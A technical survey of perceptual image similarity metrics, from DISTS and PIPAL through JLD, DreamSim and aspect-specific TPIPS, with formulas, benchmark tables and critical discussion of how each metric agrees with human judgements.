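LPIPS compares images position by position. The coarse grids of its later layers give it some tolerance for small shifts, but this doesn't help much with two photographs of different parts of the same lawn, where the blades of grass are in different places. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*, compared a picture of grass with a JPEG-compressed copy and with a second sample of the same grass. People rated the second sample above the compressed copy, but LPIPS, PSNR, SSIM, FSIM and four other metrics ranked the compressed copy higher.

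Their metric, Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), applies the idea behind SSIM to the channels of a network. It takes 1,472 channels from five layers of VGG and adds the three colour channels of the image itself, so that only an identical image can get a distance of zero. For each of the 1,475 channels it computes two similarities over the whole grid. The texture term l is SSIM's luminance formula, with the channel's average activation in place of brightness. The structure term s is SSIM's combined contrast and structure formula, computed from the variances and covariance of the activations. The constants in both are tiny. The distance is then

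D = 1 − Σ (α l + β s)

with a positive α and β for every channel, all adding up to 1.

The texture term changes which output scores better when one model paints a patch of grass flat green and another repaints it with different blades. Suppose a channel responds to the edges of blades and averages 0.5 on the reference. It also averages 0.5 on the repainted grass, so l is 1, but 0 on the flat patch, so l is almost 0. The structure term is close to 0 for both, since neither has edges in the right places. The repainted grass therefore gets the better score, whereas PSNR and SSIM give the flat patch the better score.

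Ding, Ma and colleagues checked that channel averages capture what a texture looks like. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its 1,475 averages matched those of a photograph, and the result resembled the photographed texture. They then fitted α and β both to give a distance near zero between two crops of the same texture and to match the human ratings in KADID-10k, a database of 81 photographs with 25 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths.

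The DISTS paper tested the metric on ten textures, with 15 altered versions of each, four of them undamaged crops from elsewhere in the same texture. Ten people ranked the versions. Spearman's correlation with the human ranking was 0.910 for DISTS, 0.392 for LPIPS and 0.307 for SSIM. The test favours DISTS because its fitting rewarded tolerance for new crops, which is what the test measures. On SynTEX, a database of synthesised textures built by other researchers, DISTS had a smaller but still large lead over LPIPS, with 0.923 against 0.663. On BAPPS the two were nearly level, with 68.9% for DISTS and 69.2% for LPIPS, although only LPIPS had been trained on BAPPS.

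Averaging each channel over a whole photograph mixes different kinds of content, such as the wall, tree and face in a street scene. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead computes the structure and texture terms in small windows. It uses the ratio of variance to mean in the activations to estimate the probability that each window contains texture, and weights the texture term by that probability. This version, A-DISTS, uses no human quality ratings.

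Ding, Liu and colleagues also tested older metrics on 880 pairs of images from networks that remove noise, sharpen, enlarge or compress. The human ceiling was 83.2%. A-DISTS matched 76.3% of choices, LPIPS 76.1% and DISTS 72.5%, while VSI matched 51.3% and the colour version of FSIM 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their failure may be exaggerated because the pairs came from an experiment that used metrics as training targets for networks, and an image optimised for VSI can score well on VSI and still look bad.

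### PIPAL and invented detail

Much of the difficulty comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first learns to fill in sharp, plausible texture that may not match the original. *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) presents a database built around such outputs. It has 250 reference patches of 288 by 288 pixels, chosen for textures that are hard to restore, and 116 altered versions of each. The 29,000 altered images include blur, noise, compression and the outputs of restoration algorithms, 19 of which are based on GANs.

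People made 1.13 million choices between pairs of images, and Gu and colleagues turned these into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every image starts at 1,400 points. If images A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that a person chooses A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After each choice, A's rating changes by 16 × (result − P), where the result is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, and P is the predicted chance that they would choose A. An image rated 1,500 has a 36% chance of being chosen over one rated 1,600, and it gains about 10 points if it is chosen.

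The table below gives Spearman's correlation between each metric and the final scores for each kind of image. The middle column covers images enlarged by networks trained to minimise pixel error.

| Metric | Traditional distortions | Pixel-error networks | GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.359 | 0.546 | 0.284 |
| SSIM | 0.391 | 0.690 | 0.339 |
| VSI | 0.499 | 0.694 | 0.371 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.594 | 0.678 | 0.488 |
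| DISTS | 0.621 | 0.773 | 0.553 |
| PieAPP | 0.689 | 0.810 | 0.553 |

PieAPP is a network trained directly on people's choices between distorted images. Every metric did worse on GAN outputs than on the outputs of networks trained to minimise pixel error. The deep-feature distances lost less accuracy than the others, but their correlation with human judgement was 0.55, so they still put many pairs in the wrong order.

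Metrics can do much better at ranking whole algorithms. Gu and colleagues list average scores for 12 enlargement methods from 2013 to 2019. RCAN has the highest PSNR, 25.21 dB, but its human score of 1,455 is only the fifth highest. ESRGAN, a GAN, has the highest human score, 1,534, but a PSNR of only 22.51 dB. By the Elo formula, that 79-point gap means people would choose the ESRGAN image over the RCAN image about 61% of the time. Over the 12 methods, Spearman's correlation with the human scores works out at −0.58 for PSNR and 0.82 for LPIPS.

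PIPAL's raters judged closeness to the original, so the result does not just reflect a preference for sharp images. PIPAL is therefore a better test of reference-based metrics than data such as Kukuzei and colleagues', whose raters did not see the original.

Gu and colleagues suspected that misalignment explained part of the drop. People hardly notice when a hair or a brick edge moves slightly within a dense texture, but most metrics compare fixed positions. AlexNet makes this worse because it shrinks its grids by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and a one-pixel shift can change which value that is. Smoothing the grids before shrinking them raised LPIPS from 0.486 to 0.514 on GAN outputs. This supports the explanation, but the improvement is so small that misalignment at this step can account for only a small part of the drop.

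### Distances that need no human labels

Human judgements are expensive to collect, and the retraining results on BAPPS suggest that a metric can overfit to them. Several teams have therefore tried to derive a perceptual distance from images alone.

The simplest is the Linear Autoregressive Similarity Index (LASI), from Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*. It uses no neural network and no training data. For each pixel i, it looks for the weights that best predict earlier pixels in the image from their own neighbours:

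wᵢ = argmin Σⱼ<ᵢ ω^ℓᵢⱼ (nⱼᵀw − xⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is the value of an earlier pixel, nⱼ is the list of its 12 nearest preceding neighbours, ℓᵢⱼ is the distance between pixels i and j, and ω = 0.8 makes nearby pixels count more. The 12 weights are the embedding of pixel i. They describe the local pattern, since the best prediction copies the pixel above in vertical stripes and the pixel to the left in horizontal stripes. LASI is the length of the difference between the two images' weight vectors at each pixel, averaged over all pixels.

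Averaged over the six BAPPS sets, LASI matches 68.4% of human choices, almost the same as unfitted AlexNet and about five points more than MS-SSIM. Severo and colleagues also cite later work in which more accurate image classifiers sometimes had worse perceptual scores. This is evidence against a popular reading of Zhang and colleagues' results, that better classifiers make better perceptual metrics.

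*Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) derives the information-estimation metric (IEM) from a model that has learned how probable different images are. IEM adds Gaussian noise at many strengths and tracks how the ratio between the probabilities of the two images changes with the noise. Comparing the two probabilities directly would miss differences that IEM can pick up, because two equally probable images can lie in very different regions of image space. In practice, IEM compares the errors that a denoising network makes on the two images at each noise level, which takes a great deal of computation.

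Saini and colleagues published the most recent of the three, the Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD), in October 2026. It uses DINOv2-S, an image encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. The encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, represents each patch as 384 numbers and updates these numbers in 12 successive blocks. It then outputs one list of 384 numbers for the whole image.

After the first block, the numbers for a patch still describe local detail, which a metric needs in order to detect noise or blur. Many changes to these numbers have almost no effect on the encoder's final output, however. JLD measures this effect with the Jacobian J, a table of how much each output number changes for a small change in each patch number. Averaging over many images and patches gives a matrix

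M = E[JᵀJ]

from which one can compute the expected squared change in the output, δᵀMδ, when a patch's numbers change by δ. If each patch had only two numbers, and the output responded ten times as strongly to the first as to the second, M would have 100 and 1 on its diagonal. JLD would then keep the first number and drop the second.

In the real encoder, 64 directions out of 384 account for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. A direction here is a fixed combination of the 384 numbers changing together. JLD keeps these 64 directions, which form the "lens" U, and computes

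D(x, y) = √( (1/N) Σₜ ‖ Uᵀ(hₜ(x) − hₜ(y)) ‖² ) + ½ (1 − cos(z(x), z(y)))

where hₜ(x) is the list for patch t after the first block, N is the number of patches and z(x) is the final output. The first term measures local damage, and the second catches changes that affect the whole image, such as a colour cast. Before any of this, JLD blurs the colour information in both images slightly, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness. Fitting the lens took 35 seconds on 100 unlabelled photographs.

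Saini and colleagues added the metric's parts one at a time to see which helped. Comparing all 384 numbers or just 64 random directions gave a mean correlation of 0.772 with human ratings across four databases. Using the 64 directions of the lens gave 0.905, adding the colour blur raised this to 0.911, and adding the output term raised it to 0.926. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing directions by their effect on the output.

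### Seventeen distances compared

Saini and colleagues ran the same tests on JLD, a faster version of it and 15 other distances. Four of the databases, LIVE, CSIQ, TID2013 and KADID-10k, consist of photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur, compression and colour changes. The first three have 25 to 30 original photographs each, and KADID-10k has 81. The restoration and GAN outputs come from PIPAL.

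Among the distances new to the table, GMSD compares maps of how steeply brightness changes, and NLPD compares the images after a transformation modelled on early human vision. DeepWSD and DeepDC compare statistics of network activations and are not fitted to human judgements. DreamSim compares embeddings of whole images and is fitted to people's choices between generated images. The numbers are Spearman correlations with human ratings, except in the last column, which gives the time per pair of images in milliseconds.

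| Distance | Fitted to human judgements | TID2013 | CSIQ | LIVE | KADID-10k | Mean of four | PIPAL | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLD | no | 0.877 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.624 | 12.2 |
| VSI | no | 0.895 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.876 | 0.915 | 0.450 | 9.9 |
| DeepWSD | no | 0.855 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.460 | 13.5 |
| JLD-fast | no | 0.875 | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.870 | 0.911 | 0.578 | 2.5 |
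| DeepDC | no | 0.816 | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.751 | 16.1 |
| DISTS | yes | 0.818 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.704 | 9.9 |
| FSIM | no | 0.851 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.853 | 0.900 | 0.468 | 22.8 |
| GMSD | no | 0.804 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.849 | 0.893 | 0.585 | 2.6 |
| PieAPP | yes | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.706 | 16.5 |
| DreamSim | yes | 0.812 | 0.911 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.871 | 0.759 | 51.3 |
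| NLPD | no | 0.799 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.811 | 0.871 | 0.370 | 15.6 |
| MS-SSIM | no | 0.786 | 0.913 | 0.951 | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.491 | 5.1 |
| IEM | no | 0.810 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.182 | 725.7 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | yes | 0.670 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.724 | 0.802 | 0.612 | 10.9 |
| PSNR | no | 0.687 | 0.809 | 0.873 | 0.673 | 0.760 | 0.255 | 1.4 |
| SSIM | no | 0.627 | 0.837 | 0.910 | 0.621 | 0.749 | 0.363 | 2.7 |
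| LASI | no | 0.522 | 0.840 | 0.883 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.581 | 377.6 |

IEM is so slow that Saini and colleagues timed it on smaller images and scored it on subsets of KADID-10k and PIPAL. The PIPAL subset had only 250 pairs, so 0.182 is a rough figure. LASI's low mean is surprising given its results on BAPPS, and it suggests that a good score on small patches is weak evidence of how a metric will do on whole images.

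JLD has the highest mean across the four databases, at 0.926, compared with 0.915 for VSI, which is entirely hand-built, and 0.802 for LPIPS. But Saini and colleagues, who report this ranking, also designed JLD. The lens uses no human labels, but they compared 245 configurations using the ratings in CSIQ and part of KADID-10k, and added the colour blur because of results on TID2013. They did not use LIVE or the remaining KADID-10k images for these choices. JLD came second on both, behind FSIM on LIVE and DeepDC on the KADID-10k images. Its mean over these two sets is 0.928, barely ahead of DeepDC at 0.925.

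The table also understates how well LPIPS can perform, because it uses the VGG version. The AlexNet version has a much higher mean, about 0.854, on the same four databases. VSI's strong results may be partly due to tuning. Ding, Ma and colleagues warn that researchers have reused LIVE, CSIQ and TID2013 for so long that they may have unintentionally tuned their metrics to them. DISTS has an advantage on KADID-10k because its weights were fitted to that database.

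Pairs of images with nearly equal PSNR test more directly what a metric adds to pixel error. One TID2013 photograph has a JPEG-compressed copy at 21.6 dB and a copy with colour noise at 21.3 dB. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the compressed copy 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47. JLD also ranks the noisy copy as better, with a distance of 0.129 against 0.516 for the compressed copy. Saini and colleagues found 24,623 pairs in the four databases whose PSNR differed by less than 0.25 dB. PSNR picked the image that people preferred in 48.7% of them, about the rate expected by chance. LPIPS with VGG did so in 65.3%, DISTS in 74.4% and JLD in 76.0%.

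Saini and colleagues asked ten people to judge 40 comparisons where the metrics disagreed. JLD matched the majority judgement in 24 of 28 decided cases, and DISTS in 14 of 26. The sample is too small to add much to the database results.

The metrics rank very differently in the PIPAL column. VSI, which is second on the four databases, scores only 0.450 on PIPAL, and PSNR drops to 0.255. DreamSim leads with 0.759, followed by DeepDC with 0.751, and JLD falls to 0.624. Across the 17 distances, the rank correlation between the mean on the four databases and the score on PIPAL is only about 0.3. A good score on artificial distortions is therefore weak evidence that a metric will work on the outputs of generative models.

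Some of the drop comes from PIPAL's narrower range of image quality compared with older databases, rather than from generated texture. Gu and colleagues left out severely damaged images, and rankings are less stable when images are similar in quality. Even on PIPAL's ordinary blur, noise and compression, VSI reached only 0.499, against 0.895 on TID2013. A narrower range lowers every metric's correlation, but it doesn't easily explain why DreamSim loses 0.11 while VSI loses 0.47.

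The gaps between metrics also vary with the part of PIPAL used. The table shows the validation set. On the public part, PSNR reaches 0.407, VSI 0.539, JLD 0.603, DISTS 0.615 and DeepDC 0.654. The order of these five is the same as on the validation set, but the spread is about half as wide.

### Changing the size of the images

Each filter in a network covers a fixed number of pixels. When an image's width and height are doubled, each filter covers only a quarter as much of the scene, and the network responds to different features. Saini and colleagues tested this effect by resizing all TID2013 images to shorter sides of 256 and 512 pixels and comparing the scores at each size with the same human ratings.

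At the larger size, DISTS fell from 0.815 to 0.717, LPIPS with VGG from 0.757 to 0.661 and LPIPS with AlexNet from 0.824 to 0.697. VSI and PSNR hardly changed. SSIM fell from 0.727 to 0.641, so the drop isn't limited to metrics that use neural networks. The lens term of JLD was almost unchanged, at 0.850 and 0.845, although the same patch numbers without the lens fell from 0.784 to 0.656. Saini and colleagues ran this test without the output term of the full metric.

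PieAPP did the opposite, rising from 0.618 to 0.700 at the larger size and doing best, at 0.844, on the original images without resizing. No single size therefore suits every metric. DISTS shrinks images to 256 pixels on the shorter side, and LPIPS with VGG also does better with this resizing, reaching 0.757 on TID2013 against 0.670 at the original size. However, shrinking can remove fine artefacts that a person would see at full size. Two LPIPS or DISTS scores are comparable only if the images had the same dimensions when the metric ran.

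### Refitting LPIPS to one task

General-purpose weights may not suit a particular task. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) studied people trying to recreate a target image with a text-to-image model. Each of 20 participants worked on ten targets, refined the prompt ten times per target and then ranked the ten resulting images by similarity to the target, giving 200 rankings.

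Trinh and colleagues kept AlexNet fixed and refitted only the weights with which LPIPS combines its channels. For each pair of images in a ranking, the training loss was

L = max(0, d(target, closer) − d(target, farther) + 0.03)

The loss is zero when the image that the person ranked closer has a distance at least 0.03 smaller than the other image's. If that image has a distance of 0.50 and the other has 0.48, the loss is 0.05, and training shifts the weights to correct the order.

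The refitted metric's Spearman correlation with the human rankings was 0.524, up from 0.432 for ordinary LPIPS. The intraclass correlation also rose, from 0.60 to 0.68, but this is not separate evidence. For complete rankings without ties, the version used is almost exactly 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is Spearman's coefficient. Applying that formula to 0.432 and 0.524 gives 0.60 and 0.69.

Trinh and colleagues held back 30% of the sets of target images during training, but describe the evaluation data inconsistently. They also acknowledge that they have not directly tested whether the new weights transfer to unseen images. Some of the improvement may therefore come from images used in training. They call CLPIPS a personalised metric, but fitted one set of weights to all participants, so it reflects the group's average taste.

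It is also unclear how much room for improvement remains. Participants ranked the images from their own prompts, so no two people ranked the same set, and there is no measure of agreement between people to compare with 0.524.

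## Whole-image embeddings and similarity by aspect

Deep-feature distances work best when the output shows the same scene as the reference in roughly the same layout. Subject-driven generation does not meet that condition. For example, a user might supply a photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa and ask for the same dog running on a beach. A good output keeps the dog and changes almost everything else, so its patches need not match those at the same positions in the reference. *Mind-the-Glitch* (2025) gives this as the reason that researchers turned from PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to scores from CLIP and DINO, two encoders that each reduce a whole image to a single embedding.

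### CLIP and DINO scores

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. DINO is an image encoder that researchers at Facebook trained without captions or labels. Its training rewards matching outputs for different crops and recoloured copies of the same photograph.

The image-to-image score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine distance, so more similar images score higher. Papers call the CLIP version CLIP-I to distinguish it from CLIP-T, which compares an image with its prompt. In *Noise Consistency Regularization for Improved Subject-Driven Image Synthesis* (2025), a typical evaluation, the model under test made four images for each of ten prompts, or 40 per subject. The DINO score was the mean similarity over all pairs of a generated and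 a real image. A mean of 0.75 could come from 40 images that all score 0.75, or from 20 near-copies at 0.95 and 20 failures at 0.55.

A single embedding per image tolerates changes in pose and position but loses detail. An encoder's invariance set consists of the changes that barely alter its embedding, so the distance between embeddings barely reflects them. The way CLIP and DINO were trained suggests which changes are in their invariance sets. A caption such as "oranges in a bowl" fits four oranges as well as five, in any arrangement, so training on captions does little to make CLIP encode count or layout. Training DINO on recoloured copies of images discourages it from encoding exact colour.

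*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss of colour information in whole-image embeddings. It took 10,000 random sets of three photographs and checked how often colour histograms alone, which record how much of each colour an image contains, picked the same closer image as each metric. The histograms agreed with LPIPS 65.3% of the time and with DISTS 62.9%, but with DINO only 55.8% and with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, 54.1%, where chance would give 50%. The embeddings can also lose layout. When the paper searched a collection of sketches using a photograph of a small boat in a corner, neither DINO nor OpenCLIP matched the boat's placement.

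### Agreement with people on subject fidelity

In *DreamBench++*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested how well these scores agree with people's judgements of whether an output preserves the subject. They collected 150 reference images, wrote nine prompts for each with the help of a language model, and ran seven generators on them. Seven trained annotators rated how well the outputs preserved the subject, from 0 to 4, with at least two people rating each output. The first three columns below are averages, with people's ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. The last three are Pearson correlations across the outputs of one generator.

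| Generator | People's rating | DINO | CLIP-I | Person with person | DINO with people | CLIP-I with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.755 | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.603 | −0.043 | 0.132 |
| DreamBooth LoRA | 0.571 | 0.628 | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.474 | 0.513 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.855 | 0.591 | 0.060 | 0.165 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.513 | 0.649 | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.158 | 0.274 |
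| DreamBooth | 0.453 | 0.544 | 0.753 | 0.647 | 0.547 | 0.531 |
| Emu2 | 0.410 | 0.539 | 0.763 | 0.745 | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.316 | 0.437 | 0.726 | 0.685 | 0.499 | 0.546 |

Both scores rank the generators much as people do. Spearman's correlation with the first column works out at 0.89 for DINO and 0.86 for CLIP-I. Agreement is much weaker within a single generator. For the two IP-Adapter models, DINO's correlation with people is about zero, while the correlation between two people is about 0.6, so DINO can't help choose the better of two IP-Adapter images. Averaged over the seven generators, DINO's correlation with people is 51% of the correlation between people, and CLIP-I's is 61%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to DINO rewarding overall shape over colour, texture and facial features.

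IP-Adapter-Plus has the highest DINO score, but people rated it lowest of the seven for following the prompt because its images stay too close to the reference. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that memorises its training photographs and reproduces their surroundings and style. Such a model can get very high CLIP-I and DINO scores even if it cannot put the subject in a new setting. *PSR* (2025) shows a pair of outputs in which the worse likeness got the higher DINO score because its background resembled the reference's.

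Masking out the background does little to help whole-image embeddings compare fine detail. Shan and Yin (2026), in *A Threshold-Free Visual-Semantic Matching Metric*, started from pairs of images that show one subject in two settings. An image model then repainted the same small region of the subject in each picture, so that the two no longer matched there. The correct score for a pair is the share of the subject that the model did not repaint. On 100 such pairs, the Pearson correlation with the correct score was −0.05 for CLIP and 0.09 for DINOv2. Masking the background closed almost none of the gap to Shan and Yin's own metric.

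That metric compares the subject point by point without assuming that the points line up. Two small networks read the internal features of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and produce two lists of numbers for each point. One list identifies the part of the subject, such as the left ear, and the other describes its appearance. For each point on the subject, ŝ is the best match by part anywhere in the other image, and v̂ is the best match by appearance. The score is

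Σ ŝ² v̂ / Σ ŝ²

with negative values set to zero. Suppose three points have clear counterparts (ŝ = 0.9), two of which look right (v̂ = 0.9) and one of which does not (v̂ = 0.1). A fourth point lies on a side of the subject that the other image hides, with ŝ = 0.2 and v̂ = 0.1. A plain average of v̂ would be 0.50, but the hidden point has little weight in the formula, and the score is 0.62.

This metric reached a correlation of 0.64 on the 100 controlled pairs. Those pairs came from the same repainting procedure as its training data, which favours the metric. The correct score also measures area rather than human opinion, so a ruined eye counts for less than a slightly altered flank. On the outputs of three real generators, where Shan and Yin marked the faulty regions by hand, the correlation fell to 0.44. That is still a useful signal, whereas the whole-image embeddings gave almost none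 on the controlled pairs.

### DreamSim and the NIGHTS data

Nobody trained CLIP or DINO to predict which images people find similar. Fu and colleagues did this as a second stage, with a new collection of human choices called NIGHTS. They built it as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion generated 100,000 sets of three images. All three came from one prompt of the form "An image of a" plus a category, so they show the same kind of thing but vary in pose, viewpoint, colour and number of items.
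2. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk made a forced choice on each set, with one image as the reference.
3. The voting ran for ten rounds. A triplet went on to the next round only while all its votes agreed. Some questions had an exact copy of the reference as one option, and the team threw out all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who got any of these wrong.
4. The 20,019 triplets that survived had seven unanimous votes each on average.

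DreamSim concatenates the embeddings of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO and takes the cosine distance between images. Fu and colleagues fitted it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. These have about 0.67% as many parameters as each network. The loss has the same form as the CLPIPS loss, with a margin of 0.05 between the distances from the reference to the image people chose and to the other image. The table gives the share of human choices that each metric matched on 2,120 held-out test triplets.

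| Metric | As it came | After fine-tuning on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% | |
| SSIM | 57.3% | |
| LPIPS | 70.7% | |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 93.9% |
| DISTS | 86.0% | |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| All three encoders joined | 90.8% | 96.2% |

Fine-tuning matters far more than joining the encoders. The joined version beats fine-tuned OpenCLIP by only 0.7 points, and over five training runs it averaged 95.9% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

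Because of the unanimity rule, DreamSim's 96.2% overstates how well it would do in ordinary use. If 95% of people would choose A, seven voters all agree about 70% of the time. If only 60% would, they all agree about 3% of the time. The filter removes nearly every close call, but someone comparing two good image generators mostly faces close calls. The human ceiling on the remaining images is 100% by construction, against 73.9% on the BAPPS patches. When Wang and colleagues had people pick the image that looked most different overall from a set of three, with no such filter, DreamSim matched 65.1% of the votes. That figure is not directly comparable because the question has three possible answers instead of two, but DreamSim no longer looks nearly perfect. On BAPPS it scored 68.3%, about the same as LPIPS at 68.4%.

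Fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered encoders' agreement with THINGS, a collection of human judgements about which of three objects from different categories is the odd one out. Before fine-tuning, CLIP and OpenCLIP did best on THINGS. Fu and colleagues conclude that people making quick judgements attend to appearance more than category. A simpler explanation is that the three images in a NIGHTS triplet always share a category, so the training never rewards an encoder for keeping categories apart.

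In the kinds of comparison it was designed for, DreamSim captures some of the information, such as colour, that CLIP and DINO lose. Colour histograms predict its choices on the random photographs 58.4% of the time, more often than they predict those of CLIP or DINO but less often than those of LPIPS. Mirroring the reference image changes DreamSim's choices less than removing colour or shading does, and filling the foreground with noise changes them more than filling the background. In a search test over 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renditions of everyday objects, people preferred DreamSim's results 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for OpenCLIP and 19.5% for DINO, with LPIPS and DISTS sharing the rest. This lead is smaller than the NIGHTS figures suggest.

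### Generative and discriminative encoders

The three encoders in DreamSim were trained on different tasks, which affects what each one keeps from an image. Fu and colleagues also tried a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of photographs. Before fine-tuning, it did better than CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO on BAPPS, where images differ in blur and noise, but its best version matched only 83.5% of the human choices in NIGHTS. The networks differ in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task.

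Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the task alone. A discriminative network learns which label fits an image, and a generative one learns which images are probable. Their design does both with the same outputs. The network gives each label y a score f(x)[y] for image x, and

p(y | x) = exp f(x)[y] / Σ exp f(x)[y′], while p(x) is proportional to Σ exp f(x)[y′]

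Suppose there are two labels, and the scores are (5, 1) for one image and (2, −2) for another. The first label gets a probability of 98% in both cases, but the sums of the exponentials of the scores are 151 and 7.5, so the network assigns the first image about 20 times the probability of the second. A coefficient α sets the balance in training, from 0 for purely discriminative to 1 for purely generative. The team trained 11 versions with the same architecture and data.

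On all six benchmarks, the version that best matched people had an intermediate α, often about 0.5. The benchmarks are BAPPS and tests of how glossy a surface looks, people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, errors on distorted pictures, reliance on shape over texture, and the regions people find informative. Only BAPPS tests judgements of similarity between images, and on it the mixed networks matched or beat the discriminative baselines, but not by a clear margin. The networks are also modest classifiers by current standards. The study supports training encoders on both tasks, but it doesn't show that such an encoder would improve a metric like DreamSim.

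### Similarity in a named respect

A metric that gives each pair of images one fixed similarity score cannot capture similarity by aspect, however well it is trained. For example, three pictures might show a retriever in a park, where the dog lies down in the first and sits in the others, only the second has overcast light, and only the third has autumn trees. The odd one out is the first for pose, the second for lighting and the third for background. The metric always singles out the same image, so it is right for one of the three aspects, which is no better than guessing. Goodman's objection to calling things similar without saying in what respect applies here.

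Wang and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. A language model rewrote each prompt into three variants, with instructions to make different images the odd one out in different aspects, and an image generator generated an image from each variant. GPT-5.2 then used the images to revise the list of aspects, removing those that did not visibly vary and adding others. People dragged each aspect on the revised list, such as "cat pose" or "sky brightness", onto the image that differed most in that respect. The benchmark contains about 1.04 million votes on 24,342 triplets and 257,391 combinations of triplet and aspect.

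Their metric, Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity (TPIPS), is a fine-tuned vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. It receives two images and the name of an aspect and returns their similarity in that respect. To learn from odd-one-out votes, it scores all three pairs. If images 1 and 2 are the most alike, image 3 is probably the odd one, so the similarity of each pair counts towards the image left out:

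p(k is odd) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ)

where i and j are the other two images, the sum runs over the three pairs, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities react to differences. With similarities of 0.9 for images 1 and 2, 0.6 for 1 and 3, and 0.5 for 2 and 3, and τ = 0.2, image 3 is odd with probability 74%, image 2 with 16% and image 1 with 10%. Training moves these probabilities towards the shares of human votes.

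Wang and colleagues tested three ways of comparing two images. Late fusion embeds each image separately along with the aspect and takes the cosine similarity. Mid fusion compares internal activations, as LPIPS does. Early fusion feeds both images into the network at once, so patches of one can interact with patches of the other. Agreement with people was 64.1% for late fusion, 63.8% for mid fusion and 64.7% for early fusion. The differences are small, so late fusion is the practical choice for searching a large collection, because its embeddings can be stored and reused.

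The next table gives each metric's agreement with human votes. The first column of figures covers the odd-one-out test, where guessing gives 33.3%. The others cover forced choices between outputs of 17 algorithms not used in training, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each pair of images from 0 to 10 for the named aspect. TPIPS is the early-fusion version.

| Metric | Odd one out | Editing | Compositing | New viewpoints | Image to 3D | All 17 algorithms |
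|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2% | 62.2% | 69.4% | 96.9% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 96.8% | 71.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 90.8% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| TPIPS | 64.7% | 72.5% | 75.6% | 96.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% |

LPIPS and DreamSim do better than chance on the odd-one-out test because some images do differ from the others in most respects. When the question was which image looks most different overall, TPIPS scored 66.5% and DreamSim 65.1%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. TPIPS's advantage therefore comes mainly from having information about which aspect to compare.

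Wang and colleagues report a human ceiling of 67.5% on the odd-one-out test, 2.8 points above TPIPS. On the unseen algorithms they report a gap of 10.0 points, which implies a ceiling of 89.3%. Both ceilings come from the squared formula, which overestimates the ceiling when panels are small. The odd-one-out test had about 4.7 usable votes per question, and correcting for this suggests that two different people would agree only about 59% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro matches that level, and TPIPS exceeds it. The unseen algorithms had about 3.4 votes per question, and the corrected ceiling is roughly 85%. TPIPS falls about six points short of that, so the drop on unfamiliar outputs is real but smaller than the reported gap.

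Naming an aspect does not improve results in the viewpoint column. The algorithms in this test render a scene from the position of a real photograph, which serves as the reference, so the two images line up. LPIPS does as well here as any model a hundred times its size.

Image editing benefits more from separate scores for each aspect. If a user asks for a modern office as the background, the person's face and clothes should stay close to the input photograph and the background should not. A whole-image score combines the two, so an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues dropped triplets where one candidate won on every aspect, because in most of these one algorithm had barely changed the photograph. With one score per aspect, an evaluator can look for high similarity on everything the edit should preserve and low similarity on what it should change.

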